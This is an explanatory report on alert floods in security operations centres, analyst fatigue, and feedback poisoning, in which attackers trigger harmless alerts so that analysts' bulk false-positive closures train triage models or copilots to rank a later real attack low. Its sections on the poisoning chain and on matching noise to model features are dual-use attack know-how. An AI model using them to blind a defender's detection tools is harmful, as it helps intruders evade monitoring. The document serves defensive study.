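# Alert flooding, analyst fatigue and poisoned false-positive labels in security operations

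## Alerts, dispositions and the tools that learn from them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for signs of attack. Some organisations run their own SOC and others hire an outside provider. Detection tools raise an alert when some activity matches a rule or looks unusual, and the SOC's analysts examine these alerts and respond to the real ones. Most alerts are false alarms, and analysts spend much of the working day closing them.

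Software now does part of this work, and some of it learns from analysts' earlier verdicts. An attacker who can set off many harmless-looking alerts of one kind might get analysts to close them in batches as false positives. A tool that learns from those closures might then rank the same kind of alert low when a real attack produces it. Feedback poisoning means deliberately shaping the labels a tool learns from so that its later decisions favour the attacker.

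### From detection rule to closed alert

A rule might watch a company's login page and fire when one internet address fails to log in to more than twenty accounts within ten minutes. The login server records every failure in a log that goes to a security information and event management system (SIEM), which gathers logs and alerts from across the organisation and applies rules to them. When the address fails to log in to a twenty-first account within the ten minutes, the SIEM raises an alert with the time, the address and the accounts involved. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes a similar route across the seven SOCs where its 21 interviewees worked. Alerts from security tools, system logs and background data such as vulnerability scans all go into the SIEM, and an analyst judges the output.

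The analyst first triages the alert, deciding whether to close, investigate or escalate it. In a tiered SOC, the most junior analysts (tier 1) do this and pass doubtful cases up. For the login alert, they would want to know whether any guesses succeeded, who owns the address, and whether anybody had announced a test. The last question is often the hardest. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a sudden mass of unusual network traffic that the networking team at the next desks could not explain. It came from a new security tool that somebody had deployed without telling the SOC.

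A false alarm wastes an analyst's time, but a missed attack does much more harm because it leaves the intruder inside with access to data and other machines. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that respond to security incidents, puts extra weight on missed attacks for this reason. A closed alert may also get no further review, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*.

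### What a closure records

The verdict that an analyst records on closing an alert is its disposition. In Sentinel, a SIEM product, Microsoft makes this step mandatory for incidents, which are bundles of related alerts that analysts handle as one case. Defender, Microsoft's suite of detection tools, has a similar list. Applied to the login rule, the choices look like this:

| What happened | Login example | Defender | Sentinel |
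|---|---|---|---|
| A real threat | A stranger is guessing passwords | True positive | True Positive |
| Real activity that the organisation accepts | Testers hired by the company are guessing passwords | Informational, expected activity | Benign Positive |
| Nothing relevant | A logging fault makes ordinary logins look like failures | False positive | False Positive (incorrect alert logic, or incorrect data) |
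| The analyst cannot tell | The logs that would settle it are missing | Not set (the default) | Undetermined |

Practitioners often call everything below the first row a false positive, which obscures an important difference between false alarms and benign triggers. A false alarm has no security event behind it. A benign trigger is an alert whose rule worked as written, on activity that the organisation accepts. One practitioner told Alahmadi and colleagues about rules for vulnerable versions of Java that were right every time they fired, at companies that had a lot of vulnerable Java. The same practitioner had a customer who sold furniture called a drop table. Each sale set off the alert for SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web form, because "drop table" is also the command that deletes a table of data. An analyst could reasonably call that alert a benign trigger,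 because the rule matched the words it looks for, or a false alarm, because no security event took place.

The verdicts also have different consequences. Saban (2022), in *Reduce time to response with classification*, a post on Microsoft's product blog, explains that analysts who choose "informational, expected activity" generally want to ignore the current alert but still expect to see similar ones, because a real attacker might cause the next. Analysts who choose "false positive" generally don't want to see such alerts again. So a hurried analyst who labels the hired testers' guesses "false positive" has in effect recorded that password guessing at this page needs no attention.

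One verdict can also cover many alerts. Saban's post introduced a feature that finds alerts similar to the one on screen and lets the analyst classify them all at once. In Defender, according to Microsoft, resolving an incident resolves every active alert linked to it, and check boxes let an analyst manage many incidents together. These features allow bulk closure, which means closing many alerts in one action, with one disposition, without examining each. An analyst can also use them to close forty alerts after studying each one carefully, and the disposition is the same in both cases.

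Closing alerts, even in bulk, leaves the detection rule unchanged. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how exceptions pile up in collections of detection rules, distinguishes triage, which acts on the alerts a rule produces, from narrowing the rule, which changes it permanently. Microsoft's guide to false positives in Sentinel describes an intermediate option, an exception that automatically closes later incidents with the same features and expires after 24 hours unless the analyst sets a longer period. Once a tool learns from dispositions, an ordinary closure has some of the lasting effect of a narrowed rule, even though nobody has edited a rule, and that effect may have no expiry date.

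### Why most alerts are harmless

Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, and ten of them are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious events and misfires on 0.1% of the rest. It raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred points to an attack. Making the detector more sensitive hardly helps, because catching all ten malicious events would add only one true alert. To make half of the alerts true, the detector's designers would have to cut misfires from one harmless event in 1,000 to about one in 111,000.

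The general form is Bayes' theorem. Write I for an intrusive event and A for an alert. The chance that an alert is real is then

P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I)]

When intrusions are rare, P(not I) is close to 1 and the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving about ten records. If the detector misses nothing and misfires on one record in 100,000, about 66% of alerts are real. If it misfires on one in 1,000, only about 2% are. Axelsson assumed these inputs and did not measure them, but the conclusion that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor depends on little more than intrusions being rare. He also believed that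 so few true alarms would "teach" the person on duty to ignore all alarms.

Measurements from working SOCs are scarce because organisations rarely release them. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained four years of network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, about 115 million in total, at 24,000 to 134,000 a day. About 0.01% belonged to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attack attempts, and 49% were benign triggers. At one minute per alert, 24,000 alerts would take 400 working hours, so the nine-member SOC needed automation. From 2020, a router handled some of the alerts automatically.

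These figures come from one research network that is unusually open to the outside world, and Yang and colleagues do not expect them to hold for every SOC. Commercial figures are lower, perhaps partly because people count alerts at different stages of filtering, but they also point to overload. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated.

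The Illinois figures also show that Axelsson's arithmetic, which concerns misfires, explains only part of the problem. A better detector would misfire less often, but it would still produce benign triggers, because in those cases the detector was right. One practitioner interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues said of such activity that "it just manifests in the same way as particular malware would." Telling the two apart requires knowledge of the organisation, which is mostly in the analyst's head. Yang and colleagues therefore treat benign triggers and failed attempts as noise in the labels, and as a major difficulty for any system that learns to find attacks from SOC data.

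### Triage models and security copilots

A triage model scores, ranks or closes alerts, usually after learning from past dispositions. It computes a score from features of the alert, such as the rule that fired, the account and the time of day. Analysts then work from the top of the queue, and alerts below some threshold may close without human review. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, distinguishes an alert's true label (malicious or benign) from the label the analyst assigned. A SOC seldom has the true label, so in practice a model learns from the analyst's. A feedback label is a disposition that a tool uses as training data, a stored example or a memory. Simpler mechanisms can have a similar effect. For example, WithSecure's *Closed Resolutions for Broad Context Detections*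 lists a closing code, "Auto False Positive", for cases that the system closed because they matched an earlier false positive.

A security copilot is a language-model assistant or agent that investigates alerts and proposes or records dispositions. Given the login alert, it might search the logs for successful logins from the same address, check which machines the accounts use, and return a verdict with its reasons in plain language. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common designs of such an agent on 1,247 alerts from a simulated attack scenario, using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The most important measure here is the missed-attack rate, the share of attack-related alerts that an analyst or tool closes as harmless. The five designs had missed-attack rates of 40.4% to 70.2%. The researchers' own design, in which one agent challenges the proposed verdict and another decides,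 lowered the rate to 3.1%, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other five. Nearly all the attack alerts came from the scanning of websites for weak points, so the results are weak evidence of how the agents would handle later stages of an intrusion. The agents had also learned nothing from any SOC's past closures, so poisoned labels did not cause their misses.

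### From noise to a missed attack

With the login rule, the suspected attack would run as follows. The attacker deliberately causes an alert flood, using failed logins that never come near succeeding to set off more alerts than the shift can examine. This overloads the analysts. One of them checks three alerts, finds that nobody got in, and closes those and the other four hundred as false positives. At its next update, the triage model learns from these roughly four hundred labels and starts giving alerts from the login rule a lower score. Some weeks later, the attacker makes a real attempt to guess passwords. The rule fires as it should, but the alert sits at the bottom of the queue or closes automatically, and the SOC misses the attack.

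Product documentation supports the middle of this chain. Bulk closure is an ordinary feature, and Microsoft tells customers that their classifications help tune its detections. The claim that an attacker could push one pattern through the whole chain is an inference, and the attempt could fail at several points. The analyst might block the address on the first day, or might record a true positive, which would train the model to treat the pattern as malicious. The real attack might also trigger other rules that nobody has flooded with alerts.

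The attacker in this scenario can cause activity that raises alerts, either from the internet or from a machine they already control inside the network, but they cannot edit dispositions, the model or its training data. The defender's own analyst writes the poisoned label in good faith from a legitimate account, so a check for tampering with the records would find nothing. The analyst may even be right in a narrow sense, since the activity behind those four hundred alerts did no damage. The attacker cannot see the queue, so they have to guess whether anyone closed the alerts and under what disposition.

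If a flood serves only as a distraction, the real attack has to arrive while the analysts are busy. Once the queue clears, the SOC can notice intrusions as well as it could before. A poisoned label keeps its effect after that, until somebody removes it or the model stops using data that old, so the attacker does not need the SOC to be busy on the day of the real attack.

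## How attackers generate alert noise

In 2001 Coretez Giovanni, a programmer, announced Stick, a tool that sets off false alarms in bulk. In *Fun with Packets*, he described it as a denial-of-service attack against "the human processes that support intrusion detection". A denial-of-service attack makes something useless by giving it more work than it can handle. Giovanni argued that organisations hire just enough people to deal with a normal load of alarms, so an attacker who multiplies the load can make a real attack impossible to find. Most of the deliberate noise that security firms and agencies have reported in recent years is email, and the evidence that its senders wanted to exhaust analysts is weaker.

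### Tools that set off false alarms

Stick worked against signature-based intrusion detectors, which compare network traffic with a list of known attack patterns. It read the published text rules that Snort, a free detector, used as signatures, and generated packets to match them. To save processing time, most detectors of that period examined each packet separately. A real attack over TCP, the protocol that carries most web and email traffic, begins with a handshake, an exchange of messages that opens a connection between two machines. Snort's rules did not check for the handshake, so a single packet with a forged sender address could raise an alarm without a connection.

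In Giovanni's account, Stick raised more than 450 alarms within two seconds, used all the sensor's processing power and filled the database with alarms from addresses across the internet. He asked how many people it would take to find one real attack among 60,000 alarms. At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take 1,000 working hours.

Giovanni announced the tool on 7 March 2001, in a message that Klemencic (2001) reposted the next day, and delayed its release so that vendors could prepare. Giovanni, who signed his posts as Cortez, wrote in *Re: Stick DOS* (Cortez, 2001) that RealSecure 5.5, a commercial detector from ISS, had switched itself off during testing. Roesch (2001), Snort's author, later wrote that ISS had patched its sensor to survive Stick, but he doubted that the company had made it check connections. If he was right, the patch kept the sensor running but didn't help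 analysts, because they would still receive all the false alarms during a flood.

A press article from that month blamed "malicious coders" for Stick, and security curmudgeon (2001), who forwarded the article to a news mailing list, objected to the wording. Giovanni said he used the tool to test how detectors coped under load. He explicitly stated the aim of overwhelming people, but his evidence came from his own tests and he reported no victim.

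Other programmers had similar ideas. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) list Snot, PCP and IDSwakeup alongside Stick as tools that generate traffic to fire alerts. PCP came from Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, who used it to match almost every signature in Snort's rule files. They also described what an attacker might want false alarms for, including these three uses:

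- **Noise masking.** Many false alarms, from varied addresses and of varied kinds, conceal a real attack.
- **Target conditioning.** The attacker repeats one activity until the administrator has investigated it, flagged it as a false positive and become used to it. The attacker then uses the same activity to exploit a vulnerability.
- **Statistical poisoning.** The attacker feeds false data to a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like.

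Feedback poisoning combines target conditioning, in which an analyst learns to ignore the attacker's activity, with statistical poisoning, in which software learns directly from the traffic without a human verdict. When a triage model learns from analysts' dispositions, a conditioned analyst's verdicts can train the model to ignore the activity too.

Patton and colleagues showed that they could trigger the alarms, but they did not try to condition real administrators. They found it hard to say whether anyone was already exploiting the weakness, but thought such attacks were highly likely to appear.

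### Email that buries a warning

In March 2024 the US health department's cybersecurity centre, HC3, warned health organisations about email bombing. Its *Defense and Mitigations from E-mail Bombing* (2024) treats this as a type of denial of service, in which attackers send hundreds or thousands of messages to bury legitimate transaction and security notices. *Subscription Bombing* (Payer and Wüest, 2026) describes floods of genuine but unwanted mail from senders such as mailing lists. This mail typically passes spam filters because it is harmless and its senders are legitimate.

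In February 2025, the security company Darktrace observed a case in which one user received more than 150 emails from 107 domains in less than five minutes (Alger, 2025). All of them got past the email security gateway. According to Raconteur, a data scientist found thousands of messages in her inbox in 2024, including one about a fraudulent $1,300 charge through the Apple store.

The 2024 flood was fairly clearly meant to hide the theft from the victim, although this is an inference from what she found. The thief gained time if she overlooked the charge, and there is no other obvious reason to send one person thousands of newsletters. But the flood overloaded one person, while a SOC has a queue, colleagues and software to sort the messages.

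A SOC could still suffer from the same tactic. *Email Bombing*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, includes security alerts and help-desk tickets among the messages that a flood can bury. It also describes attackers who flood an inbox, then phone the victim, pretend to be technical support and offer to fix the problem, which can give them remote access to the computer. The flood is then a pretext for the call and may not be hiding anything, so analysts cannot tell what the sender wanted from its volume alone.

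### Phishing that fills the SOC's queue

Many organisations ask employees to report suspicious email, which the SOC must then examine. The Hacker News (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this by sending thousands of crude phishing messages, emails that trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files. While reports and alerts pile up faster than analysts can clear them, the attacker sends a few carefully written messages to people with access to critical systems. According to the article, this pattern has been documented in incident reports and in red-team exercises, which are authorised mock attacks. The exercises can show that the tactic works, but not that criminals use it on purpose.

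Security Arsenal's *SOC Denial of Service* (2026), a vendor's blog post, claims that attackers are now doing this but names no incident. A simpler explanation for mass phishing is that sending more messages catches more victims at almost no extra cost, and the burden on the SOC may be a side effect. The aim to overload analysts is an inference unless there is evidence of planning, such as an attacker's own messages or a repeated match in timing between the crude and the careful emails.

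The post's example also overstates what the attacker gains. In it, a SOC can investigate 100 cases per shift and an attacker submits 200, which supposedly leaves 100 legitimate threats unexamined. Most of the waiting cases would be the attacker's own noise. Suppose that one dangerous message sits among 200 crude ones and the analysts choose at random. The chance that they don't reach it during the shift is 101/201, or about 50%. With 2,000 crude messages, it rises to about 95%. Analysts who look first at mail addressed to people with sensitive access would do much better.

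Security Arsenal recommends that SOCs be able to close alerts in bulk when they share a campaign or a subject line. This is a sensible way to clear a queue, but it might also turn a phishing flood into feedback labels. The same post warns that attackers mix harmless emails with malicious ones. If some of the malicious emails share the subject line, the bulk closure covers them too, and a tool that learns from the closure gets false labels for real attacks.

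### MITRE's entry on chaff

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a separate catalogue for attacks on AI systems, has included a technique named "Spamming AI System with Chaff Data" since 2021. (Chaff is the foil that aircraft drop to confuse radar.) An attacker sends data that increases the system's detections, and analysts waste time reviewing and correcting the errors. A newer paragraph, absent from a November 2024 copy of the entry, covers AI agents. It describes an attacker triggering many actions that need human approval, or many minor audit events, which people then waste time reviewing.

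The newer text could apply to a security copilot that asks an analyst to approve every account it wants to lock. An attacker who makes many accounts look suspicious would fill the analyst's day with requests. In both paragraphs, MITRE is concerned with the wasted time. Neither mentions tools that learn from their reviewers' decisions, although the "correcting" in the first would produce records that a triage model might learn from. ATLAS files chaff under Impact, the category for disrupting AI systems or eroding confidence in them. It mentions poisoned training data under Persistence, which covers ways for an attacker to keep a foothold. An attacker who poisons analyst feedback would be using chaff to corrupt the training data and so keep a foothold.

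MITRE rates the chaff technique "Feasible", which means it has worked in a research or academic setting, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The higher ratings are "Demonstrated", which requires a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized", which requires a real incident. The rating is only weak evidence that nobody has used chaff in practice, because ATLAS also rates deepfake phishing "Feasible", even though that entry cites a scam that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

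ATLAS also has case studies that link each step of an attack to a technique. Chaff does not appear in its case studies of attacks on Google Gemini, ChatGPT's memory or Atlassian's support software. The case study on chat assistants installed on a victim's computer does involve spam, but the attacker aims to exceed the provider's limits and get the victim banned. A third MITRE catalogue, D3FEND, covers defences and also has a page for the technique. *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* repeats the definition but lists no artifacts yet.

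### A short burst or a steady stream

An attacker could trigger four hundred false alarms within an hour or spread them over several weeks. The burst takes little effort, since a tool like Stick can produce it in seconds and nothing has to keep running afterwards, but it is also easy to notice. Patton and colleagues expected competent administrators to recognise a Stick attack and soon create countermeasures, but they considered covert false alarms more insidious.

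A steady stream takes more effort than a burst because the attacker has to keep their machines or accounts working for weeks, and the defender has another chance to block them each day. If the noise comes from a machine inside the network, the attacker also risks losing that machine. The advantage is that a steady stream adds only a handful of alerts a day to a queue that may receive thousands. Security Arsenal suggests comparing the last few hours of phishing mail with the average for the past two weeks. That comparison would catch a burst, but a slow stream would gradually become part of the average.

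The effect of each kind of noise on labels has to be inferred. An analyst may label a burst of four hundred alerts with one decision, which gives the attacker four hundred false-positive labels, or four hundred true positives if the analyst recognises a deliberate flood. The SOC will probably remember the day of the burst, so someone could remove that day's labels before the next training run.

A steady stream of alerts spreads the labelling decision over many shifts and several analysts. The labels then look like independent judgements that agree, which makes them harder to find and remove later. But the attacker also has to get past more examinations. If analysts examined the pattern 40 times, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the attacker would go undetected with probability 0.95^40, or about 13%. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because after a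 run of harmless alerts an analyst may stop examining the category at all (learned dismissal). From then on the attacker runs very little risk.

Repetition might also make detection software discount an attack, without any action by an analyst. Giovanni predicted that a detector that profiles traffic would lower the priority of a recurring anomaly, making the real attack easier to miss. He pointed to NID, a detector from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that once had such a feature. Its operators learned not to trust the score once an intrusion had begun, because NID came to treat the continuing attack as normal. Those intruders were not trying to train NID, and Giovanni only hypothesized that forged attacks would have the same effect.

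### Why poisoning needs a closer match

Almost any noise can distract analysts, and variety helps. Giovanni built Stick to draw on a detector's current signatures because defenders could easily filter out a fixed set of alarm patterns. That variety would hinder poisoning, because a model that receives one false-positive label for each of four hundred rules learns very little about the one rule that the real attack will trigger.

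An attacker who wants to poison labels needs noise that looks harmless when an analyst inspects it, because otherwise the analyst will record a threat. The noise also has to resemble the later attack in the features that the tool learns from, because otherwise the labels won't affect the attack's score. Newsletters are harmless however closely anybody looks, but they have almost nothing in common with a stolen payment or a break-in, so they meet only the first condition.

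The two conditions conflict, because the more the noise resembles the attack, the more likely an analyst is to see it as one. In the login rule example, failed password guesses used as noise should be labeled true positive even if nobody gets in. The attempt therefore fails at the first step unless the analyst assumes that activity that did no damage was no threat.

Suppose the analyst makes that mistake. The noise and the real attempt set off the same rule, but in the real attempt one login succeeds. If the triage model uses only the rule, the time of day and the number of accounts, it can't distinguish the two, and the false-positive labels lower both scores. If it also uses whether a login succeeded, it can learn that alerts with only failures are harmless and still rank the successful attack high. The attacker therefore benefits when the tool doesn't record everything the analyst checks.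 Timing can create the same gap, because the alert may fire and be scored before the successful login. The login result then helps only if the model scores the alert again later.

In 2001 the match was easier to achieve. A detector that ignored the handshake could not distinguish a lone forged packet from part of a real connection, but an administrator who investigated might find that no connection had existed and dismiss the alarm. Patton and colleagues proposed that detectors check for the handshake and the data's direction. To trigger such a detector, an attacker has to open a real connection, which is more work than forging a packet and makes it harder to hide where the traffic comes from.

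Attackers also usually don't know which features the tool uses. They could imitate as much of the planned attack as possible and leave out only the harmful step, but this gives the analyst more reason to be suspicious. If the model relies heavily on the sender's address, labels on alerts from one address will have little effect on how it treats an attack from another, and the SOC may have blocked the first address before the attack.

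Given these difficulties, an attacker might not choose to make noise at all. SOCs already dismiss many benign triggers, and an attacker who can imitate the activity behind them could benefit from the existing labels. An attacker inside the network might be able to find out what that activity is. An outsider would have to guess, but if they make their own noise, they at least know what they sent.

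## What frequent false alarms do to analysts' decisions

In 2013 attackers broke into the network of Target, a US retailer, and installed malware to steal customers' card details. A detection tool that Target had recently bought for $1.6 million raised an alarm. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's SOC in Bangalore noticed the alarm and escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action, perhaps because the team there was sceptical of the tool. This is weak evidence that false alarms teach analysts to dismiss real attacks, because the analysts in Bangalore, who had to sort the alarms first, correctly escalated this one.

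If the idea is correct, an alert flood could hide an attack without affecting any software. Feedback poisoning requires only that analysts close harmless alerts as harmless. How analysts react to false alarms still matters, because it determines which labels they record and whether they would notice a real attack that the model ranked low but did not close.

### What analysts report and do at work

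Before their interviews, Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming and four did not. Estimates of how many alerts are real ranged from one in 100 to 50 in 200. The interviewee who put the share of false positives at 99% added, "but we still have to look at them", which is evidence of tedious work but not of analysts ignoring alarms.

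The researchers conclude that checking false alarms can lead to burnout and eventually desensitisation. Some interviewees described losing respect for alarms, particularly when a tool gave no reason for firing. Others described pressure to raise alarms. An engineer at an outside provider said that most analysts are afraid not to raise an alarm with the customer, so they raise many "to be on the safe side". Some SOCs, however, judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissal. The same number of false alarms might therefore make one team careless and another too cautious, depending on which mistakes their managers punish.

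Practitioners also disagree about whether false positives are a serious problem. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of how SOC staff view language models, cites earlier research that links burnout to the volume of false positives. It also cites a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues, whose interviewees were more concerned about managers focusing on the wrong metrics than about false positives. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since many analysts do not count a benign trigger as a false positive. Interviews are also a poor way to find out how many attacks analysts miss, because an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never learn about the mistake.

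Incident records are better for this purpose. The Illinois SOC that Yang and colleagues studied had reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years. It had detected 66% of them on the same day, although by 2018 its monitoring tool was raising tens of thousands of alerts a day. The researchers could compare 11 of the attacks with the alert logs. Even an analyst who read every network alert with full attention could not have detected four of them from those alerts alone. Blaming false alarms for every missed attack would therefore overstate their effect. But the logs record only times, addresses and categories, not how carefully anybody looked at an alert.

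In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) asked five junior analysts at a commercial SOC to think aloud while they investigated alerts. The analysts were master's students with about three months' experience. Two analysts investigated each of 200 alerts, for a total of 400 investigations. The researchers took 178 harmless alerts from the SOC's own data and added 22 from attacks that they had replayed into its sensors. The SOC counted failed attacks as harmless.

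The analysts took a median of eight steps to investigate an alert from a successful attack and four for a harmless one. They looked for evidence about the attack itself, such as whether an outside address was known to be malicious, in 89% of the investigations of attack alerts and 54% of those of harmless alerts. Much of this difference is just efficiency. In 24 investigations, an analyst dismissed an alert because a web server had returned a "404" error, meaning the requested page did not exist, which left little reason to look further.

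Other shortcuts relied on memory. One analyst said, "We have another SSH brute force, which happens quite often", referring to password guessing against a remote-login service. The analysts used what they remembered about related alerts in 22% of investigations, but only once did they search the records to see how often an alert had fired before. This could help an attacker who has been producing the alerts for a few weeks, because the analyst remembers that the pattern is common and does not check when it started. Kersten and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that a fixed order of checks, which includes looking at related alerts, raised the odds of a correct classification by 167%. That suggests the shortcuts reduce accuracy to some extent, though an analyst who skips a check will often still reach the right verdict.

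In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) assessed both analysts' verdicts and their reasons. They gave 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking countries 30 minutes to judge six cases from its own past alerts, four harmless and two real. The analysts classified 60 of the 72 cases correctly (83%). Of the 24 answers on the two real threats, 19 were correct, four called the threat harmless (17%) and one was blank. The analysts had about five minutes per case and no flood of alerts. The sample is far too small to generalise from, but it suggests that analysts miss some attacks even when the queue is short.

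Only 22 of the 60 correct verdicts came with a valid explanation. In a case involving alerts about developers' ordinary network traffic, 11 of the 12 analysts gave the right verdict, but only one could properly explain it. Some participants confirmed that they went by what felt normal. An analyst who relies on that feeling will also accept an attacker's activity if it feels normal. Another participant wrote "action was prevented, it is OK", which is close to the reasoning an attacker would hope for after a flood of failed logins.

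Even the researchers classified one alert inconsistently. They list an alert about a routine Windows connectivity check as a trivial false positive, but a footnote calls it a true alarm because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the nine analysts whose dismissals were counted as correct missed a true alarm.

### An experiment with 50% and 86% false alarms

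*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (Layman and Roden, 2023) compared people who saw many false alarms with similar people who saw few, which none of these field studies did. Layman and Roden recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington in 2019 from computing mailing lists, the university's IT security office and two security courses.

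Each participant played a junior analyst who decided whether to escalate or dismiss each alarm. All the alarms concerned "impossible travel", meaning logins to one account from two places too far apart for the time between them. In one example, an account logged in from Seattle and Moscow within 1.75 hours. The screen showed successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider, and the likelihood that the user had a VPN, which can make a person appear to be somewhere else. A playbook listed typical travel times and explained how to recognise harmless cases.

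The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false ones, or 86% false. Both also saw two check questions, and the researchers removed one participant who failed one of these. They told nobody how reliable the detector was or, during the main task, whether a decision had been right. The results for the remaining 51 participants were as follows:

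| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| Share of true alarms escalated, median | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Share of true alarms escalated, mean | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Share of escalated alarms that were true (precision), median | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Share of all decisions that were correct, mean | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

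The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in the share of true alarms caught was not (p = 0.098). Participants who faced frequent false alarms took about 40% longer, which suggests that they had not become careless. The researchers suggest that these participants spent more effort on verification, or had seen too few true alarms to learn what one looked like. One participant in the 86% group reported escalating many doubtful cases "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". Layman and Roden conclude that a high rate of false alarms made people escalate too much rather than too little.

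*ContextBuddy* (2025), a study of an AI assistant for alert investigation, found a similar tendency. Participants who worked without the assistant correctly judged 84.6% of the detector's true positives but accepted every false positive as real.

However, the fall in precision in the Wilmington experiment is less informative than it looks, because precision falls when true alarms are rarer even if people behave the same way. The means in the table imply that the 50% group escalated about 28% of the false alarms it saw and the 86% group about 23%. Someone who escalated 78% of true alarms and 28% of false ones, like the average member of the 50% group, would escalate about 5.5 true alarms and 12 false ones if given the 86% group's alarms, for a precision of 0.31. The 86% group's actual median was 0.33, so the change in the mix of alarms is enough to explain the drop.

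Participants in the 86% group still escalated too many alarms, about 15 on average when only 7 warranted it. In a real SOC, senior analysts would have to examine the extra ones, which could frustrate an attacker who wants quick false-positive labels. But the senior analysts might instead confirm that the alarms are harmless, which would give the labels more authority.

The result for missed attacks is also uncertain. With seven true alarms per person, one extra miss lowers a participant's score by 14 percentage points, so the experiment could easily fail to detect a moderate effect. The mean missed-attack rate was 22% in the 50% group and 31% in the other. The difference might be due to chance, but it would matter to a SOC if it were real.

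Participants also had little reason to dismiss a doubtful alarm. They received a raffle entry or course credit no matter how well they did, and nobody complained about unnecessary escalations. Most were probably less experienced than a working analyst, although Layman and Roden point out that SOCs often give triage to novices. The sessions lasted about an hour, much less than a shift. Both groups saw the same number of alarms and had no deadline, so the experiment tested the effect of a high share of false alarms, not of an alert flood.

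### When real threats are very rare

People searching for something are more likely to overlook it when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It would be a problem for security even if attackers never flooded analysts with false alarms, because almost everything analysts examine is harmless.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, used simulated office email to test how the rarity of attacks affects people's ability to detect them. Each participant handled 300 messages containing sensitive personal information, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each tenfold drop in the rate would reduce accuracy by about the same amount. The researchers call this a "prevalence paradox". A better filter stops more attacks before they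 reach a person, but that person then becomes worse at noticing the rest.

The researchers also considered causing the effect on purpose, as a way of hacking the human operator instead of the software. An alert flood would do this if it made real attacks a much smaller share of what analysts see. However, at the 1% attack rate, each participant saw only three attacks in 300 messages. Participants were also doing clerical work on ordinary mail, whereas a SOC analyst knows that a detector has already flagged each item.

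A person can miss more threats because they have become worse at distinguishing threats from harmless items, or because they demand more evidence before calling something a threat. Signal detection theory separates these with two numbers. Write H for the share of true alarms that somebody escalates and F for the share of false alarms that they escalate. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

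where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, with z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A positive c means a bias towards "no threat", and a negative c means a bias towards raising the alarm. Somebody with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 has d′ = 2 and c = 0. If this person becomes more reluctant to escalate and both shares fall, c rises, and they miss more attacks even if d′ stays at 2.

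*Characterizing Human Performance* (Speed, Wheeler and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States that used these measures. In the first experiment, people searched for a perfect letter T among Ls in 1,000 trials over about two hours. Depending on the group, a T appeared in 500 trials, 100, 10, or only the last. Speed and colleagues say that people generally develop a "no threat" bias when most alarms are false. They also cite laboratory searches in which targets appeared in as few as 0.078% of trials and people found fewer than 27% of them.

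Their second experiment was closer to security work. Participants watched videos from a fence fitted with alarms and decided whether a person, an animal or the weather had set off the alarm. The researchers wanted professional guards but could recruit only from Sandia's general staff. There were 12 participants, and the attackers in the videos were too easy to spot. The researchers still saw the patterns they had expected, especially in the response bias. With so few people, this is a hint at most, and watching a fence differs from reading logs.

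Applying the same formulas to the average results from Wilmington gives a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.09 for the 50% group, and a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about +0.12 for the 86% group. So the participants who saw more false alarms were, if anything, slightly more inclined to dismiss an alarm, as the prevalence effect predicts. This is a rough calculation from group averages, and the underlying difference in detection was not significant. Still, the experiment does not contradict the prevalence effect as clearly as its precision figures suggest.

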